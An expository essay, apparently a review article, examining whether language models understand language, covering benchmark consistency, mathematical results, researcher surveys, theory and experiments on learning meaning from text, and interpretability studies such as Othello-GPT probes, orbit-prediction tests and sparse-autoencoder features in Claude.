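Each of the five best models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. Random errors would explain some of this fall, because a model that gets each answer right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The best models could solve every family when allowed several attempts, so they had the ability but sometimes failed to use it. Weaker models were much less consistent, and one had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do and what it did reliably.

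About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Extra reasoning helped far less with these than with questions about text and symbols. A model that miscounts mugs may have understood the question but misread the picture. The results are therefore a better reason to distrust how models interpret images than to deny that they understand language. The results also don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues picked questions that models had got wrong.

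AI also succeeded at difficult tasks in the same period. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Kelly and colleagues note that by November AI had helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. They also cite a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The original Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

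Anyone who thinks that models understand nothing needs another explanation for these results. The models can't have memorized the proofs, because nobody had written them down. At a public debate in March 2025, described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Emily Bender argued that putting text into a model and getting text out tests only how closely it models its training data. But the training data contains no solution to an unsolved problem, only methods that a proof might combine. Human mathematicians also learn their methods from books and papers, and people give them credit for combining them.

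A better explanation is that the program searches, generating an enormous number of attempts and using a proof checker to reject the bad ones. Chess computers beat the world champion largely by searching, and few people concluded that they understood chess as a grandmaster does. But there are far too many possible proofs for blind search to work, just as there are too many possible conversations for Block's machine to be built. The program has to propose steps that are much better than chance, and the sceptic still has to explain how it does this.

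Searle can account for a formal proof more easily, because he assumed perfect answers from the start and a computer can check such a proof by the shapes of its symbols. He can say that the machine proved the theorem without understanding it. But then proving a hard theorem is not in itself a sign of understanding, although we treat it as one in people. The keystone argument could justify this double standard, because a person who can prove a theorem about primes can surely also count coffee mugs, while the same inference fails for a model. That is a reason not to infer one of a model's abilities from another, but not a reason to deny that the model understands the theorem it has proved.

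Mathematics also leaves out much of what people do with language. A model could prove theorems without recognizing that a guest who says "It's cold in here" wants the window shut. If understanding has separate parts, a system may have much more of one than of another.

### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that the dispute may be hard to settle because people and models understand in different ways. In their account, human understanding depends on concepts, which are compact mental models of how things cause one another. People build these from little data and use them to predict, explain and imagine what would have happened otherwise. Their example is the history of astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravity, a simpler theory that explained far more. Language models instead rely on an immense number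 of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer think this might count as a new kind of understanding, one that allows predictions no person could make, such as AlphaFold's predictions about proteins.

They leave three possibilities open. The first is that it is a mistake to talk of understanding in systems that associate words with words. People connect "tickle", for example, to a sensation that a model has never had. The second is that models form something like human concepts, despite having no bodies. The third is that models form no such concepts but achieve the same results through correlations.

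The proposal helps explain how a system can prove theorems yet miscount mugs. But *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or say how to evaluate it, and proposes a framework in which people specify the questions, answers and explanations they require in a given case. Without some such limit, any method that gives good answers could count as a kind of understanding, even looking them up on Block's tape. Mitchell and Krakauer would presumably want to exclude that, and would then have to say something about what must happen inside the system.

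In 2022 they expected large statistical models to do best where a lot of knowledge has been recorded, and human intelligence to do best where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. Mathematics doesn't fit this division well. It has a huge written record, but an open problem is by definition one whose solution isn't in that record.

### What researchers believe

Polls can show whether experts agree, though Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines think by taking a Gallup poll. In May and June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, asked researchers in natural language processing whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". About half (51%) agreed, and 67% agreed for models that also have access to non-text data such as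 images.

These figures come from 327 researchers who had recently published in the field, about 5% of those eligible. (Mitchell and Krakauer give 480, the number who completed the survey.) The even split partly reflects who took part. In the United States 61% agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. A more balanced sample might well have produced a majority against. Michael and colleagues also left "understand" undefined, so some respondents who disagreed with each other may have meant different things by the word.

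Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers therefore seem to think that a model could learn to understand language from text, but nobody could confirm this from the text it produces. Even Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who argued against Bender in the 2025 debate, said that benchmarks don't show understanding and that people can judge it only by questioning a model in depth.

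Newer surveys have covered the related concepts of knowledge and intelligence. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 34% of computer scientists said that language models know things and 31% said that they don't. Among philosophers, 11% said that they do and 54% that they don't. More people in both groups said that such models could know things in theory: 55% of computer scientists and 24% of philosophers. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields, including linguistics and neuroscience, and found that 29% considered current systems intelligent. The respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. They answered before the mathematical results of 2026, which bear directly on reasoning at least.

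## How much about the world can be learned from text

A model could learn to understand language from text alone only if text contains enough information for a learner to work out what the text is about. Bender and Koller used thought experiments to argue that it doesn't. Other researchers have since proved theorems about idealised learners and run experiments on real models. Some of these experiments are close to the tests that Bender and Koller called ridiculous.

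### Learning which expressions are equal

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, replaced the octopus with a mathematical learner. It studies a formal language, such as a programming language, but can't run any programs. The only information it can request is whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the kind of information unit tests provide. The learner can request any such comparison, so it has an advantage over a language model, which gets only the ones that programmers happened to write down.

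The learner must give every expression *e* a representation μ(*e*). It succeeds if another program can compare any two representations, without asking more questions, and get the right answer in every context κ:

compare(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′), κ) = "same" if and only if *e* and *e*′ have the same value in κ

Merrill and colleagues say a learner emulates a language's semantics when it can represent expressions so that it can tell which ones have the same value. They proved that this is always possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" has the value 8 both on its own and inside "2+6+4". The learner can go through all possible strings, shortest first, and query whether each equals "2+6". The first match is "8", so the learner represents "2+6" by the position of "8" in the list.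 It will give "4+4" the same representation and correctly treat the two as equal. It still has no information about the number eight except which expressions equal it.

Most programming languages aren't strongly transparent, because a variable such as *x* can have different values in different programs. This doesn't always defeat the learner, but Merrill and colleagues constructed a case in which it does. Consider this program:

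```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Every program in the language looks like this, except that another number may replace the 7 and the last line may print *True* instead of *leq()*. *M* is the same in all of them and may be infinite, but the learner doesn't know what it is. The learner has to find out when *leq()* and *True* have the same value. If it asks about 7, a thousand and a million, and is told each time that the two are equal, *M* could still be infinite, in which case they are always equal, or it could be 1,000,001, in which case they differ from that number onwards. Asking about larger numbers leaves the same uncertainty about still larger ones, so no learner that stops after finitely many questions can be right about every language in this family, or in technical terms, emulation is uncomputable.

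The theorem supports Bender and Koller less than it first appears to. It requires the learner to always be right, for numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find *M* quickly by repeatedly halving the range. The difficulty also isn't specific to text. Someone who could run the programs would see *True* printed for 7, a thousand and a million without getting any closer to knowing *M*. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, since what "it" or "the dog" refers to changes constantly, but they say they prove nothing about natural languages.

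Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tried something similar with real networks. They trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on lines stating that two logical formulas, built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", had the same value. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an untrained network. When they changed the language so that the surrounding symbols could invert a symbol's value, accuracy fell to about 80%, which suggests that dependence on context made the values harder to learn but not impossible.

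The kind of text also mattered. When the training lines equated only different formulas, the probe did no better than guessing. Adding lines that equated a formula with itself raised its accuracy to 92.7%. A learner may therefore need some seemingly pointless sentences to find out what a sign like "=" does.

Wu and colleagues also studied a kind of context dependence in English. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" may be true while "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is false, although both names refer to the same man. They found that the largest GPT-2 model and BERT represented this poorly. Both models are now very old, so the result provides little evidence about current ones.

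### Learning what follows from what

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that a perfect model of what people write would contain information about which sentences entail which, if the writers followed certain principles.

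They begin with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose these speakers can only say the two sentences about John's cats or stop talking, and that a third believe he has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*.

| First two sentences | Probability |
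|---|---|
| at least two, at least two | 4/108 |
| at least two, at least one | 4/108 |
| at least one, at least one | 13/108 |
| at least one, at least two | 4/108 |

Someone who has said "there are at least two cats" is as likely to add "there is at least one cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because a speaker who believes the first also believes the second. Someone who has said "there is at least one cat" is less likely to add "there are at least two cats" than to repeat the first sentence, because some of these speakers believe there is only one. In general, for such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*), where *p*(*xy*) is the probability of saying *x* and then *y*. Anyone who knew these probabilities could work out the entailment without knowing anything about cats.

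Real people don't choose true sentences at random. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore also consider speakers who try to be informative and brief, following principles that Grice proposed for conversation. For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*, end) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the speaker stops. Roughly, the equation holds when saying *y* after *x* is as uninformative as saying *y* twice. A later erratum added that the test may also give a false positive when two sentences nearly contradict each other.

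The proof applies to exact probabilities, which are much harder to estimate from a finite amount of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3's training text contained. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A network can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, but training does little to make its estimates accurate for texts as rare as a sentence immediately repeated. The researchers therefore doubted that the test would work on the models of the time.

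*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. In theory, a sentence that follows logically from the previous one should be unusually improbable, because it adds nothing. In practice, the models gave such sentences higher scores than other continuations. When higher scores were taken as a sign of entailment, the test picked out entailments well above chance on all the broad collections, and it worked better for models that predicted text better. For pairs that depended on "and" or "or", however, the original version of the test worked better.

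To find out why their result was reversed, Merrill and colleagues searched reviews, news, books and encyclopaedia articles for sentences that followed from the five before them. They checked the results by hand and found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences qualified. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis, as when a customer complaining about a lemon in a beer adds "Not an orange- a lemon." They also sum up reviews and state the conclusions of arguments. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a better theory of how people explain things might predict the reversed result, but they don't yet have one.

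These results show that a model's predictions contain information about entailment, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents entailment itself. An entailed sentence often shares words and subject matter with the sentence before it, and this overlap alone could raise its probability. The theory would have helped rule out this explanation if it had predicted the results correctly.

### Programs with their inputs and outputs

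Entailment is a relation between sentences. The Java test was more demanding, because a model had to learn what programs do from the code alone. Jin and Rinard (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, but their training data included more than code, since each program came after five examples of an input and the resulting output.

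The programs control a robot called Karel on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and used rows of tokens to represent the grids before and after each program ran. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in this text. They then gave it new pairs of grids and had it write a program that would turn the first grid in each pair into the second. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs worked.

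Bender and Koller thought that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model this way, so their result is good evidence that the condition is unnecessary. The result doesn't show what a model could learn from programs without inputs and outputs, so it doesn't settle the original test.

The training text never described the grid halfway through a program. Jin and Rinard trained probes to find out whether the network's internal states contained the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction. One of these probes averaged 79% across the three. But the internal states might have been just a record of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned what the instructions do and calculated the robot's position itself.

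To test this, they swapped the instructions' meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move forward", for example. They recalculated where the robot would have gone and trained a new probe on the same internal states. If those states recorded only the list of instructions, a probe should do equally well with either set of meanings. The new probe averaged only 67%, which suggests that the network had represented the real meanings. With a more powerful probe, the gap between the real and swapped meanings shrank from 12 points to 6, so probes may still be computing some of their results themselves rather than reading them from the network.

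In this experiment, the robot's whole world consists of tokens. This doesn't undermine a claim about programs, because text can record their inputs and outputs. But it limits what the result implies about words like "coconut", which refer to physical objects that text can only describe.

### Pictures without captions

Bender and Koller's other test involved photographs without captions. It is harder than the task Michael gave the octopus, who saw a few examples of colours before he had to identify the rest, because here the learner gets none.

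Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to do it by comparing similarities. A vision model represents pictures of cats as closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of aeroplanes, and a language model represents the corresponding words in a similar pattern. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between two groups of pictures, *i* and *j*, and let *Y* contain the similarities between words. A matching π assigns a word to each group. The best matching is the one that minimises

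the sum over all *i* and *j* of the mismatch between *X*ᵢⱼ and *Y*π(*i*)π(*j*)

Ten groups have 3,628,800 possible matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. A random matching gets 10% right on average. Most of the vision models did better than that. The best one, DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, reached 80% on one set of pictures and 100% on a set of sharper pictures of the same ten kinds of object.

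For this result, people had already sorted the pictures into ten groups, one for each of ten words. When Schnaus and colleagues let a program form the groups itself, accuracy fell to between 27% and 51%, depending on the models. Accuracy also fell as they added more kinds of object, even though they had used the correct answers to choose sets of objects that would be easy to match. They also say that a phrase such as "freedom of speech" may have no picture to match.

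Methods have improved quickly. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, pool several vision models and several text models instead of matching one of each. They tested 21 combinations of models five times each. Matching one pair at a time failed in 68 of the 105 attempts, while the pooled method aligned every pair. Pooling also reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.010, where error is the share of candidates that end up closer to an item than its true partner, and random guessing would give about 0.5. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) describes a system that generates images from captions without being trained on any caption paired with an image. The images show the right general kind of thing in the right kind of scene, and adding some real pairs improves the details.

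Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did use matched examples, but only for some words. For every word, they found the direction in a network's internal activity that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to work out how to rotate the directions in Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only from text, onto those of a model that can describe pictures. "Elephant" and "dog" weren't among those words. They subtracted Llama's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the second model's representation of a photograph of a dog. The model then answered that the picture showed an elephant. They got similar results with image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Once some words are matched, the same rotation matches many others, much as Michael expected.

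These experiments make the photograph test look much less absurd than it did in 2020, but the models still fall well short of passing it. Bender and Koller wanted the model to count the jumping dogs in a picture, and working out which pictures show dogs is only the first step.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Blind matching can work only if vision models and language models organise things in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do. According to their "Platonic representation hypothesis", networks converge on a common representation of reality as they get larger and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows of the real objects behind them.

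Huh and colleagues tested 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and for its caption the ten most similar captions according to a language model. They then counted how many of the same items appeared in both lists:

overlap = (number of items in both lists) / 10

Stronger language models had more overlap with vision models, which they took as a sign of convergence.

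Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that this measures only broad similarities. If a collection contains just one other picture of a car, both models will choose it because nothing else is closer. In a collection with thousands of cars, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. For one pair of models, the average overlap was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

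When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between images and text hardly changed as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore agree about broad categories but not about the order of things within them. Longer captions helped only until they reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models didn't continue the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

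*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly answers this last objection. The Wikipedia captions are short and often uninformative. With careful human descriptions of the images instead, language models that did better on a test of general knowledge overlapped more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66), and newer models also followed the trend. Performance on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with overlap, which makes sense if pictures and text share more information about ordinary objects than about arithmetic. Even with good captions, the overlap was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

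Other critics question the scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes an "Aristotelian" alternative by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, who compare each score with the one that randomly paired inputs would produce. According to Koepke and colleagues, this correction removes most of the evidence for overall convergence but leaves the similarity between near neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike (0.86 on a common measure of similarity) than trained ones (0.61). Some of the agreement between language models must therefore come from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world.

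The strong form of the hypothesis now looks doubtful, but text could contain a great deal about the world even if it is false. Two people can know the same facts about a thousand cars and sort them differently, one by shape and the other by manufacturer. Similarly, two models with a low overlap organise things differently but may still contain the same information.

### Colours and bodily experience

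Colour is a good test of what text leaves out, because people learn about it mainly by looking. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a system that arranges colours by how people perceive them. Jin and Rinard describe the two arrangements as geometrically aligned. The way people write about colours evidently preserves some of the relations among the colours themselves, which is the sort of thing Michael's octopus learned.

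Xu and colleagues covered far more words and senses in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by language models. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is and how strongly people experience the thing it names through a particular sense or part of the body. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that don't involve the senses or movement, less close on sensory features and least close on features related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people's ratings on features related to vision.

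This pattern is expected if text contains less about some kinds of experience than others. People often write about whether they like flowers, but rarely about what their hands do when they pick one. The comparison between models with and without images is less conclusive, because such models usually differ in other ways too. Ratings are also only an indirect measure of what a model has learned, since a model could learn a good deal about how people use their hands and still be bad at expressing it as a number on a scale.

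### Information that nobody uses

Bender and Koller were too pessimistic about how much text contains. A learner can get many of the relations among kinds of things from text, often including which sentences follow from which. The pattern of these relations can be distinctive enough to match words with pictures. Fine perceptual detail and bodily experience are harder to recover. But each experiment that linked words to something outside language relied on another source for the link, such as photographs or measurements of colour. For a learner with only text, the same pattern of relations can still fit more than one world.

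Information that someone could recover is also very different from information that a model understands. By the 2022 theorem, an enormous table of sentence counts would contain information about which sentences entail which, but it would understand as little as Block's tape of conversations. Somebody would have to know the formula and apply it to get the entailments out. Likewise, in the picture experiments, the researchers' program found the match between words and images. The language model had no access to the images and did not use the match.

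Jin and Rinard's model is a more promising case, because it wrote working programs and its internal states contained the robot's position. But a probe can find information that a network never uses, so the model might choose its next instruction without relying on that position. To find out, researchers would have to change the position represented inside the network and see whether the model then wrote a different program.

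## What is found inside the models

Suppose a model is given "The bridge is closed" and continues "so the lorries took the long way round". The network might represent the road, the river and the blocked crossing, and use them to infer what the lorries would have to do. Or it might have learned a huge number of separate associations, such as that "long way round" is more probable after "closed", without any internal state that corresponds to a bridge. Researchers call an internal representation of what a text is about a world model if the network uses it to produce answers. Critics suspect that networks mostly learn unconnected surface regularities instead.

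Behaviour alone may not settle which of these is true. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. A picture of a floppy-eared dog with slit pupils would show which rule describes the answers better, but not what inside the network produces them. Budding says that a network has "tacit knowledge" of a rule only if the rule describes an internal structure that causes its answers.

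### Probes and interventions

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activity. A probe tries to read one piece of information from this activity. To find out whether a network represents which hemisphere a place is in, researchers would give it thousands of place names, record the activity **x** at one layer for each name, and label each record "north" or "south". They would then train the probe to find a list of weights **w** and a number *b* such that

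**w** · **x** + *b* is positive for northern places and negative for southern ones

where **w** · **x** means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. If the probe also gets new places right, the activity contains the information. This is a linear probe, the simplest kind. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that used linear probes to find latitude and longitude in Llama 2.

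Even then, a powerful probe may have computed much of the result itself, as Jin and Rinard suspected of theirs, and a simple one may have found a by-product that the network never uses. An accountant's handwriting may show that she is left-handed, but that has no effect on her sums. A network's activity can also contain several descriptions of the same situation, and a probe can't show which one the network uses.

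To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers alter the network's activity until the probe gives a different reading, then let the rest of the network run as usual and check the output. The output has to change in a way that matches the new reading, because careless damage to the network would change the output too. For example, if the edited activity represents Sydney as a northern city, the network should start to predict snow there in January.

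### Othello-GPT

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour several times, so nobody can tell from the list of moves who holds a square without working through the game.

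The network received only a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, with no information about the board, the rules or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was 0.02%.

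They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the share of squares each probe misclassified at its best layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe could do some calculation of its own, but that didn't help it much with the untrained network. So training must have produced most of the information about the board.

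For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose one square and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output showed a different disc there. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activity from earlier moves, which still reflected the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting as errors the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position. Without the edit, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the new board.

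They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach. The network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the most impressive result in the study, because the training games can't have contained those positions. The network was evidently choosing moves from its representation of the board, even when the board was impossible.

The linear probe had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". Linear probes then identified the state of the board almost perfectly. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two.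 A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researchers may have looked for it in the wrong form.

Beckmann and Queloz add that the directions the probes found for neighbouring squares lie close together, so a plot of them looks roughly like the board. This evidence is less conclusive than the edits, because Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the same grid in an untrained network, and it is unclear whether the trained network uses the arrangement.

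### A bag of local rules

Jennifer Lin and colleagues concluded in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) that Othello-GPT works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. A person who learns Othello instead learns one rule for trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board. One of the model's rules, for example, updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons respond to patterns that make a given move legal. Others track how far the game has gone and make edge squares more probable towards the end. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact procedure, but thought it unlikely.

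One reader of the post replied that a bag of rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. The network has only eight layers, and applying one general rule to every square might take as many resources as learning separate conditions for each.

These local rules are compatible with the board model. The network can store the results of local rules in a shared record of the board, and later layers can use that record to find the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as working in these two steps. Lin's results mainly concern how the network computes the board, and Li's edits show that it then uses the result. The local rules do undermine the assumption that a network with an accurate picture of the board must have learned the rules of the game in a general form.

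A patchwork can also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its board representation near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its top prediction. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached about 7% by the 58th move.

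Cao and colleagues also used probes to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and playing on the opponent's turn. They then tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A technique that separates the activity into simpler components raised the figure to about 75%. These results are only correlations so far, because Cao and colleagues have yet to test whether changing the activity makes the network break a particular rule.

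The quality of the board model depends heavily on the training games. Li and colleagues trained a version on about 112,000 games by expert players, and its top prediction was illegal 5% of the time. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others later found that a network trained on championship games may allow a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced a small share of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. There are fewer expert games than random ones, and experts avoid bad positions, so a network can predict their games well by learning what they usually do. Most human writing is probably more like expert games than random ones.

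Some networks represent more than the current state of a game. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a transformer, represents the best moves several turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Leela isn't a language model, but the result counts against the view that transformers can learn only local rules.

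### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Predicting what happens next doesn't always require knowing why it happens. Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' positions very accurately before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity.

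Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using the correct forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system. It predicted the forces at the other positions poorly.

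In a larger version of the test, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where "∝" means "is proportional to". The network's predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with a simple learner that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

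They applied the same idea to Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and checked how it labelled new games. If the network bases its labels on the board, it should give the same label when different orders of moves lead to the same board, and often give different labels to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so having learned to play legal moves didn't help. With other kinds of network, earlier training raised the score for the same board but lowered it for different boards.

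Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two boards can have different discs but allow the same next moves, so training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it distinguish them. When they trained one network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

These results don't contradict Li's edits. A network can use a representation of the board to choose its moves without being able to use it readily for a new task. A schoolchild may know a times table well and still not think to use it to work out the area of a room. The extra training also changes the network's parameters, so the test measures how easily the network can acquire a new skill as well as what it had learned before. But if understanding includes applying knowledge to new problems, as most people think,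 Vafa's test comes closer to measuring it than a probe does.

*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), traces part of the failure to how Vafa's group encoded the data. The group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. The network began with no information about which intervals were adjacent, and never fully learned it. A linear probe could recover the positions only roughly, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

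Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the networks learned to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions a network could use. The figures below show how accurately linear probes could recover each quantity, where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
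|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

When given a long history of positions, the network computed the ellipse, as Kepler had. When given only the current and previous positions, it computed the force, because under Newton's laws those two positions determine the next one. The network with the long history predicted orbits more accurately, so training for prediction alone would have favoured Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues got Newton's by withholding the earlier positions, which they knew to do because they already knew the law. They also relied on probes, so they have not shown that the networks base their predictions on these quantities.

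A network that predicts a planet's positions from the elliptical shape of its orbit has a model of the world, though a shallower one than Newton's, because the ellipse is a fact about the planet's path rather than about the sequence of numbers that describes it. Vafa's results are therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying law, but weaker evidence that networks learn only surface regularities.

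### Tracing circuits in Claude

Othello has 64 squares, so researchers know exactly what to look for in a model trained on the game. They usually don't know in advance what a production language model might represent. Its neurons are also hard to interpret individually, because a layer can represent many more things than it has neurons, with each neuron contributing to many of them.

Researchers deal with this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. They call these items features and label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers held this feature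 at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

That edit shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The labels are less certain because people choose them after looking at examples. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that some features may be statistical artefacts of the method.

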